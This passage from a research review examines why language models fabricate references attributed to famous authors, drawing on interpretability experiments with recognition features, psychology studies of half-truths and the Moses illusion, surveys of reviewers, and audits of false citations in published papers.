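3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. The model then answers with whatever seems most likely, whether or not it has the fact.

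The stand-in is only an approximation, so the team went back to the real model and changed the strength of the features there.

| Question | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of Michael Batkin, an unknown name | Declines | "Known answer" features up | Names a sport, seemingly at random |
| Sport of Michael Jordan | Basketball | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
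| Sport of Michael Jordan | Basketball | "Unknown name" features up | Not enough to make it decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" features up | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Wrong paper | "Known answer" features far down | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most direct evidence on fabricated references. Several of the features that respond to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressing them made the model decline again. Once the model is going to answer, a famous paper in the right field is a good guess, so the wrong title needs no special explanation.

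The third row of the table doesn't fit the account, which implies that strong "unknown name" activity should produce a refusal. The team also had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they try it on, and they published the successes. So the experiment shows that this mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often it causes a false reference.

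### Similar features in smaller models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found features of this kind in models that anyone can download. One of those colleagues was Neel Nanda, the researcher named as an author of an invented paper in GPTZero's list.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers train it to minimise

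‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries)

where x is the hidden state and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the long list. The first term penalises lost information and the second penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance. With so few entries active at once, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Each entry also has a direction d in the hidden state, and researchers can strengthen it artificially by replacing x with x + αd. This is called steering, and α is the dose.

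The team asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (learned settings), about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. For each entry they computed

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

and looked for entries that scored well on all four kinds of entity. For "unknown" entries they reversed the subtraction. The best ones were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" entry in the 2-billion model responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

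Strengthening the "unknown" entry made the chat version of the smaller Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the "known" entry reduced them only slightly. The 9-billion-parameter model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

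Strengthening the "unknown" entry also interfered with recall. It made attention heads, the parts of the network that carry facts from the name to the point where the answer begins, attend less to the name.

Both teams found signals that separate familiar from unfamiliar names and affect refusals, but the signal with the most effect differed between the models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, raising the "known" features made the model answer, while raising the "unknown name" features did not make it decline. In Gemma, the "unknown" entry had most of the effect. The general idea therefore has support in more than one model, but the detailed mechanism may differ from model to model.

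Ferrando and colleagues also discarded every entity about which the model got some facts right but too few to count as known. With those entities, the model is most likely to recognize the name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Their experiment shows that a model can tell LeBron James from a stranger, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the name is familiar and the fact is missing. They separately looked for a signal that predicts errors among questions that a first-generation Gemma model answered. The best signal ranked a correct and an incorrect answer in the right order about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

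### Do newer models decline by default?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Kazei gave 784 questions to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B, and found directions in Gemma and Qwen that turned wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. In Qwen, only about a third of those openings became actual refusals. In the other cases the model went back to answering, and forcing it to begin with the same word worked just as well as steering. In Gemma, the model that Ferrando and colleagues had steered, 87% of the openings became refusals under strong steering and 30–40% under weaker steering. Ferrando and colleagues' result therefore seems to hold for strong steering, which they also used.

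All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, and nearly all questions about such events mentioned a year. The refusals therefore do not look like responses to unfamiliar names. On questions about older, obscure facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, the model was wrong two times in three and never declined. Kazei concludes that the model answers by default. But a question about the Academy Awards contains a famous name, so a recognition mechanism could also have kept the model from declining. Kazei did not test this by varying the names.

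A larger study also found that answering comes first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They measured

Δ = z(answer) − z(decline)

where z is the score that the model gives to the likeliest first token of each kind of reply. A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer. It is roughly a sum of contributions from the parts of the network, so the team could see where each push came from. Over the first 80% of the layers the total moved towards answering, even when the model eventually declined. The push to decline came late and was often too weak: for 27% of unanswerable questions Δ still favoured an answer.

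However, their labels for the parts are rough. Switching off the parts labeled as promoting answers made the models answer more often. The questions either had no answer or lacked a necessary document, so they did not test the effect of familiar names.

These results need not contradict the ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that a model naturally guesses before fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant and teaches it to decline. Models learn to decline to very different degrees. In *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57% of short questions that Wikipedia could answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4%. It is plausible that Anthropic's models of that period had a strong default to decline, and much less plausible that GPT-4o did. A model that almost never declines will also fabricate papers for unknown authors,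 so a familiar name can make little difference to whether it answers.

### Three hard cases

If recognition depends on the name, a model asked about an obscure author with a famous namesake will probably answer as though the user meant the famous person, unless other words in the question point elsewhere. Nobody seems to have tested this with references. In the closest experiment, *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) put the names of 995 public figures into short texts about everyday life and asked three recent models what the texts revealed about the person. One text read "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The correct answer about her occupation was that it could not be determined from the text.

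OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17% of the time, and never did so for invented names in the same texts. Sharing a surname or first name with a famous person had no effect. The rate was 31% for people with lasting fame and 7% for those who had only a single burst of attention, so the degree of familiarity seems to matter. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the overall rate to 29%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in the occupation, although they recognised 93% and 99% of the figures.

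Luna's behaviour fits the prediction, but the texts did not say that this Sheryl Crow was somebody else, and most readers would also think of the singer. The errors disappeared when Wang and Song added a sentence saying that the person only shared a famous name, and also when the text gave a conflicting occupation. A user who adds an obscure author's university and field might therefore avoid the confusion, at least with these models.

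When a question pairs a famous author with an obscure topic, the mechanism predicts that the model will answer, because the name is familiar, and that the answer will be false, because the model has no such paper to recall. The chatbots that gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have failed in this way, but nobody examined their internals to check. The Karpathy question is slightly different, since any of his papers would have been a correct answer.

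Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied a similar kind of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because the two names often occur together. The team blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as associated. For Llama, the results varied with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia:

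| Subject's popularity | Correct | Wrong, associated | Wrong, not associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model gave far more correct answers about familiar subjects, but it also made associated errors about them. Its internal activity during these errors looked much like correct recall, and methods that use that activity to detect errors did poorly on them. Training the model to decline worked for 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones. This suggests that a made-up paper in a famous author's usual field would be especially hard for a model to withhold. It would not explain every error about famous people, because most wrong answers were unassociated even for the most popular subjects.

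The account gives no clear prediction for an invented name paired with a real institution. The unfamiliar name should make the model more likely to decline, the familiar university should make it more likely to answer, and Lindsey and colleagues did not test which effect is stronger. Even on its own, an invented name does not always make a model cautious. When Wang and Song asked models about names they had made up, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 15% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. Some of these names may belong to real but little-known people.

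*HalluLens* includes questions about invented businesses in real places, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. The models it tested, all from 2024, declined less and invented more for places mentioned moderately often. This suggests that a familiar place doesn't simply make models less cautious, since the best-known places would then have had the most inventions. Li and Shi asked about invented researchers, which is closer to the case of fabricated authors because their questions normally state a person's role, affiliation and field. Hardly any model produced a true fact about these researchers, but a model scores zero on that measure whether it declines or makes up a biography. Li and Shi also recorded how often models declined and published the replies, so someone could check which the models did.

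### From one question to everyday references

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku show that a familiar author's name can make a model answer when it would otherwise decline. The same effect may produce many of the fabricated references in student essays and published papers, but that is an inference. Nobody seems to have repeated the Karpathy experiment on a later Claude model or on a large set of authors.

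The inference is strongest when a user asks for work by a particular person. A model that declines to answer about unknown authors but guesses about known ones will attach its fabrications mainly to real, well-known people. That would help explain why invented references disproportionately name prominent scholars.

But people often ask for papers on a topic, as Niimi and Chen and colleagues did in their tests, and such a request may not include an author's name for the model to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics also suppress the tendency to decline, but their experiments used questions about named people. When a request names no author, the model writes the authors' names after it has started to answer, so those names cannot have caused it to answer. It may pick famous ones simply because they are common in its training text.

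## Whether partial truth makes people believe a false claim

Invented references often carry the names of well-known scholars, but a name helps a reference get past readers only if it makes the reference more believable. Psychologists have run many experiments on false claims that come with true statements or contain familiar or nearly correct details. The results bear on three explanations that are easy to confuse:

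- True statements make people trust the speaker, and the trust extends to whatever else the speaker claims.
- A familiar element, such as a known name, makes the whole claim feel true.
- A claim that closely resembles something people know gets through because they don't compare every detail with what they remember.

These explanations make different predictions. If trust is the cause, true statements should make a false one more believable only when they come from the same speaker. If familiarity is enough, a known name should make any claim more believable, even one unrelated to that person. If people overlook errors that are close to the truth, a wrong name should go unnoticed only when it fits the rest of the claim.

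### Trust in the speaker

For *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti and colleagues (2022) wrote short social media posts, each with a premise, the word "therefore" and a conclusion. In one post, the premise was that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, which is true, and the conclusion was that sustainability means putting the environment before people, which the team classed as a myth. They took the statements from a pretest in which liberal and conservative students agreed about which were true.

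In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post and rated how truthful and honest it was. Posts that began with a true statement got higher ratings than posts that began with a false one, and whether the second statement was true or false made no significant difference. People rated a truth followed by a falsehood about as highly as two truths.

A second experiment, with 425 people and posts about genetically modified crops, found the same pattern only in participants who scored low on "bullshit receptivity", a tendency to find depth in meaningless sentences such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Everyone else rated all four kinds of post about the same. A true opening can earn trust only from people who notice that it is true, so the half-truth effect is not simple gullibility.

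Participants rated the whole post, never the false conclusion by itself, though Barchetti and colleagues describe their result as greater belief in a false claim. Participants also never saw the conclusion alone, so the experiments don't show how believable it was without the true premise. They may also have rated posts with a false premise lower because the argument was bad, whatever they thought of the speaker.

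Szegőfi, Stanciu and Heintz (2026) avoided both problems in *Dressing-up disinformation*, a preprint from Central European University. Szegőfi's doctoral thesis, *Gaming epistemic vigilance* (2025), describes the same three preregistered experiments in more detail. The team wrote short texts on art, health, biology and history. Each contained a doubtful target claim and some "dressing" claims, which people considered accurate but which gave no reason to believe the target. Participants read a text, saw it again with the target underlined, and rated only the target, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate).

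| What accompanied the target claim | Average rating of the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.69 |
| True claims before it, same speaker | 3.33 |
| True claims after it, same speaker | 3.34 |
| Implausible claims, same speaker | 2.57 |
| True claims, different speaker | 2.41 |
| Implausible claims, different speaker | 2.39 |

True claims from the same speaker raised the target claim's rating by about 0.6 points. Implausible claims of similar length did not, so message length doesn't explain the increase. The true claims also raised the rating of the opposite claim. The same facts can't support both a statement and its denial, so the true claims can't have worked as evidence. The effect disappeared when a different speaker made the true claims, which fits the explanation that they increase trust in the speaker.

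In the last experiment, 296 people could bet up to 10 pence on each target claim and got back three times their stake if it was true. They bet on 64.5% of the claims that stood alone and 70.1% of those that came with true claims. The effect therefore persists when mistakes cost money, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, a bet is weak evidence of belief, because at those odds betting makes money on average whenever the claim has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. The ratings don't show belief either. Adding true claims made the doubtful ones seem less doubtful, but 3.33 is still below the middle of the scale.

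The team also modelled a listener who judges the speaker and the claims together. A knowledgeable speaker always labels a claim correctly as true or false, and an ignorant speaker guesses. In a simplified version with single probabilities, let k be the listener's probability that the speaker is knowledgeable and d the probability that the dressing claim is true. Once the speaker has asserted the dressing claim, k becomes

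k′ = kd / (kd + (1 − k)/2)

If the listener gave the target claim a probability t beforehand, then after the speaker asserts that too, the probability is

t′ = t(1 + k′) / (t(1 + k′) + (1 − t)(1 − k′))

Suppose a listener is unsure about the speaker (k = 0.5), doubts the target (t = 0.25) and is nearly certain of the dressing claim (d = 0.95). Hearing the target alone raises its probability to 0.50. Hearing both claims raises k to 0.66 and the target's probability to 0.62. If the listener already trusts the speaker (k = 0.95), adding the dressing claim raises the target's probability only from 0.93 to 0.96.

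A listener who reasons carefully can still be misled, especially by a stranger. *Dressing-up disinformation* recommends giving people independent information about the source, because urging them to pay attention would not remove the effect.

The model fits one result badly. It predicts that an implausible claim will lower trust in the speaker and so make the target claim less believable. If the companion claim has a probability of only 0.25, the formulas put the target at 0.40 instead of 0.50. In the experiment, an implausible companion claim made no significant difference, perhaps because the ratings were already low. The team also didn't ask participants how much they trusted the speaker, but inferred trust by comparing one speaker with two. That comparison was between 78 people in one experiment and participants in another. The preprint's total of 817 participants also seems to include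 140 people who only rated statements in a preliminary test.

### The conflict over order

Barchetti and colleagues found that a true statement makes a false claim more believable only if the true statement comes first. Szegőfi's team found no difference between the two orders, and their data were nearly eight times as likely if order has no effect as if it has one.

The most likely reason is that participants answered different questions. Someone who rates a whole post must judge a true part and a false part together, and the opening may influence that rating most. Someone who rates one underlined claim can use the rest of the text, before or after it, as evidence about the speaker. In the formulas above, the order of the claims makes no difference to a listener who has heard both and is willing to revise an earlier judgement.

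The word "therefore" may also matter. It presents the opening statement as a reason for what follows, so a false opening weakens the argument more than a false ending does. Szegőfi's texts did not present the true claims as reasons for the target claim. Timing explains less, because participants in both studies read everything before giving a rating. A direct test would use the same texts with and without "therefore" and collect both kinds of rating.

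When a reader judges whether one entry in a bibliography is genuine, the task is closer to the one in Szegőfi's experiments. If the results of those experiments also apply to bibliographies, genuine entries before or after a fake one could make it more believable.

### Familiar elements

People judge a statement to be truer if they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that repeats some of them. They rate the repeated statements as truer even if those statements are false, and sometimes even if they contradict what the participants know.

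A common explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that they are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for truth. Other things that make a sentence easier to process have a similar effect. People judged statements truer when they appeared in high-contrast colours, and judged the rhyming "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies". Warnings weaken the effect of repetition. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that the effect was more than twice as large when they did not tell participants beforehand that some statements would be false.

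If fluency makes claims feel true, a claim with one familiar part should feel somewhat truer than an entirely new one. McLennan (2023) tested this in three experiments, reported in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*. Participants first rated how interesting they found 40 trivia claims, such as "the Nile flows northwards". Later they judged a second list of claims as true or false. Some were exact repeats, some were new, and some had one familiar part, such as the false claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

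| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 578 | 445 | 409 |
| People in the analysis | 292 | 208 | 208 |
| Delay between the lists | 10 minutes | About 3 days | About 3 days |
| "True" answers, repeated claims compared with new ones | +25 points | +15 points | +13 points |
| "True" answers, partly familiar claims compared with new ones | −4 and −5 points | −2 and +3 points | Within 1 point |

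Where the last row gives two figures, the first is for claims with a familiar subject and the second is for claims with a familiar verb and object. Repeating the full claim had a large effect every time, while repeating only part of it had essentially none.

McLennan ran the later experiments to test two objections. The first was that after ten minutes, people might have remembered the original claim and rejected the altered one, so Experiment 2 used a longer delay. The second was that people might judge how easy a claim is to process by comparing it with neighbouring claims, so in Experiment 3 each participant saw the partly familiar claims alongside either repeated claims or new ones, but not both. Neither change produced an effect.

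All three experiments lost many participants. In Experiment 1, 173 people did not finish, 84 could not describe the task they had just done, and 29 had looked up the claims online. In each of the other two, 181 people never started the second session, which left the samples at about half the planned 400. The 95% confidence intervals in Experiment 3 extend to 7 points, so a benefit about half as large as that of full repetition remains possible.

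McLennan prefers a different account of the illusory truth effect, the referential theory, in which a claim feels true when its parts are connected in memory. Repeating the whole claim strengthens those connections. Reading about the Nile makes the river more familiar but does not connect it with Asia. By the same reasoning, a familiar author would not make an unfamiliar title feel true, because the reader has no memory that connects them.

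However, McLennan tested recent repetition, not fame. Each claim was partly familiar to some participants and new to others, but the Nile was equally famous to both groups. The experiments show that one extra encounter with a name does little to make people believe a false claim, but they didn't test names that readers have seen for twenty years, such as a well-known scholar's.

Belief may also depend on how much of the claim is familiar. McLennan discusses two earlier studies that changed a single word in a claim. People first read that most accidents at work happen on Mondays, and later that most happen on Fridays. When tested immediately, people in both studies judged the altered claim less true than a new one. One study also tested people after a week, and they judged the altered claim more true than a new one, presumably because they had forgotten the original day. An invented title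 that begins like a real one, as in Niimi's "RFM and CLV" example, might likewise be easier to believe.

### Close matches

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in 1981. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but people who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as though nothing was wrong. Their study used only four such questions, but later studies with dozens of them also found high rates of this error.

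The wrong name has to suit the story. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, nobody fell for it. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, compiled the results of two decades of experiments, and several of them point the same way:

- In a Dutch study, people missed 29% of wrong names that were closely related to the right one and 16% of those that were less closely related.
- In another, participants first learned to associate the wrong name with other words in the sentence. This raised the share of missed errors from 30% to 44% for closely related names and from 17% to 32% for others.
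- In an American study, people noticed 91% of unrelated names, 77% of names that merely sounded similar, as when Louis Armstrong walks on the moon, and 67% of names with a related meaning. When a name was similar in both sound and meaning, they noticed 51%.

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tried to find out why people miss these errors. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, summarise how they ruled out three possibilities:

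1. People might notice the error and answer anyway, to be helpful. Noticing would then be the easy part. In fact, participants were faster and more accurate when they had to ignore errors than when they had to report them.
2. People might misread the name. They would then spend less time on it when they missed the error, but they spent at least as long.
3. People might fail to recall the fact. But participants who had just studied the facts fell for almost as many distorted questions as those who had not, 31% against 35% in Büttner's table.

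The remaining explanation, the partial-match account, is that people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it overlaps. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament men who received instructions from God and are associated with water, so Moses overlaps enough to be accepted in a question about Noah's ark, while Nixon does not. Partial matching is usually sensible because people seldom hear a fact in the exact words they learned it in.

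Knowing that there may be errors does not protect people well. In the first of Speckmann and Unkelbach's four experiments (914 participants in total), every question came with the option "can't say", and the instructions explained when to choose it. The 98 students in that experiment still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some may not have known the facts, since a separate group of students answered only 70% of direct questions about them. Paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

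Telling people to put accuracy first seems to work better. In an experiment that Büttner lists, it reduced missed errors from 33% to 18%. Expertise also helps, but Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, conclude that even experts sometimes take the same shortcut, so they don't always use knowledge that is readily available to them.

People sometimes catch more errors only because they have become more suspicious of every question. Kamas and colleagues had 29 students study facts with the critical name ("NOAH"), the answer ("TWO") or nothing in capitals. The students later missed 24% of the errors when the name had been capitalized and 33% when the answer had, but capitalizing the name also made them reject slightly more of the correct questions. The team therefore calculated both sensitivity, which measures how well people tell distorted questions from sound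 ones, and bias, which measures how ready they are to call any question distorted. Sensitivity was nearly the same in all three conditions (0.90, 0.87 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect), so the capitals had mostly changed the bias.

Similarly, a reviewer who is told that authors' names in references are often wrong may catch more fabrications but also raise more false alarms. A more specific prompt might work better. In another of the team's experiments, a preliminary question that stressed how the right and wrong names differ cut missed errors from 42% to 30%, according to Büttner's table. For a reference, the equivalent might be to ask the reviewer what the named author works on.

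### What carries over to a false reference with a real author

The Moses illusion is a good model for how readers miss the wrong authors on a real title, as in the "Fast inference from transformers" reference in GPTZero's list. A specialist who knows the paper could easily overlook the two false names, just as people overlook that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah.

The Moses illusion is a poorer model for an invented paper. Participants in these experiments overlook a contradiction with something they know, that Noah built the ark. But hardly anyone knows every paper that Neel Nanda has written, so a reader who accepts the invented Nanda reference has no such memory to overlook. The reader judges, reasonably but wrongly, that Nanda might well have written it. Reading more carefully would not help, because only a search could reveal the error.

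The experiments on trust concern the person who gives the reference, not the person named in it. If their results apply here, a fake reference is more convincing when readers recognise some of the references around it as genuine. This would help an invented article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" as much as one credited to a famous scholar. The experiments therefore support the worry about a few fakes in an otherwise sound bibliography, but they give no reason to think that a real name inside a fake makes it more convincing.

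A real name could still lend its reputation to the claim, as a respected news organisation's name does. *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 2,580 British WhatsApp users a message with true or false news about climate change or voter identification. Some messages carried the BBC News logo and a link, and others named no source. The false messages with the logo were very close to anchored fabrications. One false message predicted that the Earth would cool by 2°C this century.

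People rated messages as more accurate when they carried the BBC label, by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They responded to false messages with the label much as they did to true messages. The label also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, but it did not significantly change whether they planned to check the message online. All these effects were small, and the label explained at most 1% of the differences between answers.

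This experiment compared a real source with no source, not with an invented one. Vaccari and colleagues cite four other studies in which people found news from established outlets more credible than news from fictitious ones. But an established outlet is also better known and more respected than one the researchers have just made up, so reputation could explain the whole difference. Vaccari and colleagues also describe a Hong Kong study in which naming the source made no overall difference to whether people thought a story was false.

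Hameleers reports in *Covid-19 disinformation* that false stories about the pandemic were most credible when they stayed close to the facts. But stories that depart further from the facts also tend to make less plausible claims, so this finding does not isolate the effect of the true parts. Van Moort and Rapp (2026) note in *Supportively beneficial or convincingly problematic?* that researchers know little about how the context of a false statement affects whether people take it up.

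No published experiment seems to have varied whether a fabricated scholarly reference names a real author or journal. So the argument's second premise, that real parts make people more likely to accept the whole, is plausible for references but untested.

A suitable experiment would show researchers a mixture of genuine and fabricated references in their own field and ask, before they could look anything up, whether each paper exists. Every invented title would appear with different authors for different participants: a well-known researcher in the field, an equally well-known researcher from another field, or an invented person. The journal would be real for some participants and invented for others. Some people would see the reference among genuine papers that they are likely to recognise, and others would see it alone. The explanations then predict different results:

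| Change to the fabricated reference | Trust in the person citing | Familiarity of the name | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known author from the same field instead of an invented one | No effect | More acceptance | More acceptance |
| Well-known author from another field instead of an invented one | No effect | More acceptance | Little or no effect |
| Genuine, recognisable references around it | More acceptance | No effect | No effect |

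The study should also include a real title with the wrong authors, then ask participants who wrote the paper. Their answers would separate people who overlooked the error from people who could not have known. The genuine references are needed to measure bias, because a famous name may make people more likely to accept any reference, true or false. If the effect were as small as that of the BBC label, a comparison of two groups on a single reference would need roughly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having each person judge many references would reduce that number.

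The references should appear without any surrounding text, because citations may also affect how much people trust the answer that contains them. In a second stage, participants could look up any references they liked, to test whether a familiar name also makes people less likely to check.

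## Whether readers and reviewers check references

A false reference can also go undetected because nobody looks it up, no matter who its supposed author is. The evidence on how much people check comes from experiments with members of the public, a survey of researchers, and audits that count false references in published papers.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot. They had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in square brackets that revealed a web address when participants held the mouse over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got random ones taken from the results for other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each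 answer from 1 to 10.

Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The rise of about 0.4 points is small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and answers with five citations scored about the same as those with one.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which puts it 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than with no citations, depending on how the team coded the participants who saw none. When participants had checked a random citation, trust averaged 7.55, which is not significantly different from 7.73.

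The gap between random and relevant citations is puzzling, because anyone who didn't use the mouse to check a citation saw the same number in brackets either way. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Even if a random address had lowered the rating of each of those 193 answers by a full point, the overall average would have dropped by only 0.1. Part of the gap may be chance. Each person rated ten answers, but the main test of the number of citations treats the ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

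Li and Aral (2025) provide firmer support from a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

So a citation can increase trust even if it includes no familiar name or the source doesn't exist. But both experiments tested members of the public judging answers, and citations may do less to increase the trust of a researcher reading a bibliography in their own field.

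### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. The team prefers the second explanation, which follows the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means you stop monitoring them.

One result supports the team's explanation. After participants checked a citation, their ratings of the next three answers did not fall significantly, even if the citation was random, so checking did not seem to damage trust in the chatbot. But participants checked an answer before they rated it, so an irrelevant citation could still have lowered that answer's rating. Because participants chose what to check, the data cannot separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to tell some people to check citations and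 others not to.

Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so a click isn't always a sign of doubt.

Ding's experiment also defined checking loosely. Participants only had to move the mouse to see a citation's address, without opening the page itself. Still, 58% never did so. Participants who saw five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101) than those who saw a single citation (24 of 96), perhaps only because they had more chances.

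### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers have more reason to check than chatbot users do. Xu and colleagues, who tested 13 models for invented titles, also surveyed researchers in AI, computer security and related fields. They advertised the survey on social media and emailed 300 authors and programme committee members. They received 97 replies and discarded three as inconsistent.

The survey's headline figure is that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly, but only 30 people answered that question. Seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 said they skim it and five said they do not look at it. Even if these 30 were a random sample of reviewers, the true figure could be from about 59% to 88%. People who care about citations may also have been more willing to answer, in which case reviewers in general check references less than these 30 do.

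When asked what they look for in a bibliography, 28 of the 30 reviewers chose missing related work, and only ten chose whether the listed papers exist. Half said they rarely or never click on a DOI to see whether a paper is real. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. A reviewer can therefore read a bibliography with some care, looking for missing work, and still not notice an invented paper.

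Xu and colleagues also report that 41.5% of researchers copy references without checking them. That figure includes everyone who said they had ever copied an entry from the internet unchecked. Of the 94 respondents, 13 said they did so often and 26 said rarely. This kind of copying mostly spreads mistakes about real papers. For example, the team found the same wrong title for the well-known image recognition paper "AugMix" in 16 conference papers, and traced it to a website's citation button.

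Unchecked chatbot suggestions are more dangerous. Of the 75 researchers who used AI tools, 65 said they always verify a reference from one, even if it looks perfect. Thirteen admitted citing a paper that an AI tool suggested without reading it in full. Xu and colleagues warn that people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, and the number of false references in print suggests that some of these respondents did.

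### Why spot checks miss most fabrications

Checking every reference takes a long time. When Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 suspicious references in published papers, 16 assistants took about a month to check each one at least twice. Reviewers also have more papers to read than before. According to Fortune (2026), the main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 in 2023.

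A reviewer might instead look up a few references at random. If a paper has n references, f of them false, and the reviewer looks up k, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − C(n − f, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 40 references, one of them false, a reviewer who looks up five has a 12.5% chance of finding it. Three reviewers who each pick five independently have a 33% chance between them. This assumes that every search gives the right verdict, so the fabrication usually survives even when an anchor does nothing to protect it.

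Papers that contain false references often seem to have only one or two. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences and confirmed at least one false reference in 295 of them. In 199 of those, their program had flagged only one or two references as suspicious. They think that only a reader who knows the cited work well is likely to notice such cases.

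### A placeholder in a published paper

Readers can spot some fabrications without a search. A NeurIPS 2025 paper on simulated cities for training robots contains two references by "Firstname Lastname and Others". One also has a note that its web address or arXiv number is still "to be updated". Shmatko and colleagues list both and suggest which real papers the authors may have meant. The titles are close to real ones, so the references are not wholly invented, but "Firstname Lastname" is obviously a placeholder. A paper on a related simulator credits a real article to "John Doe and Jane Smith".

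These references passed review without deceiving anyone about who wrote them. So when a reference to a plausible paper by Neel Nanda passes the same review, that is no evidence that his name deceived the reviewers. Ansari's explanation, that reviewers accept references because the names are familiar and the titles sound right, needs a different kind of evidence.

The placeholders do not prove that nobody looked at the references, either. A reviewer may have noticed them and thought them too trivial to affect the decision. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 61 of 94 researchers said they would raise a single incorrect citation only as a minor comment. Conferences also let authors revise a paper after acceptance, so the reviewers may have seen a different bibliography.

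### How many fabrications get through

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin and five co-authors checked 111 million references from papers released between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles).

A program searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the title of each reference and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not scholarly works and corrected titles that the program had misread. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that were still unmatched.

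Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, because databases have gaps and programs misread bibliographies. The team therefore did not label individual references as false. If u₀ is the unmatched share before chatbots, u the share in a later month and n the number of references in that month, the estimated number of fabrications is

n · (u − u₀)

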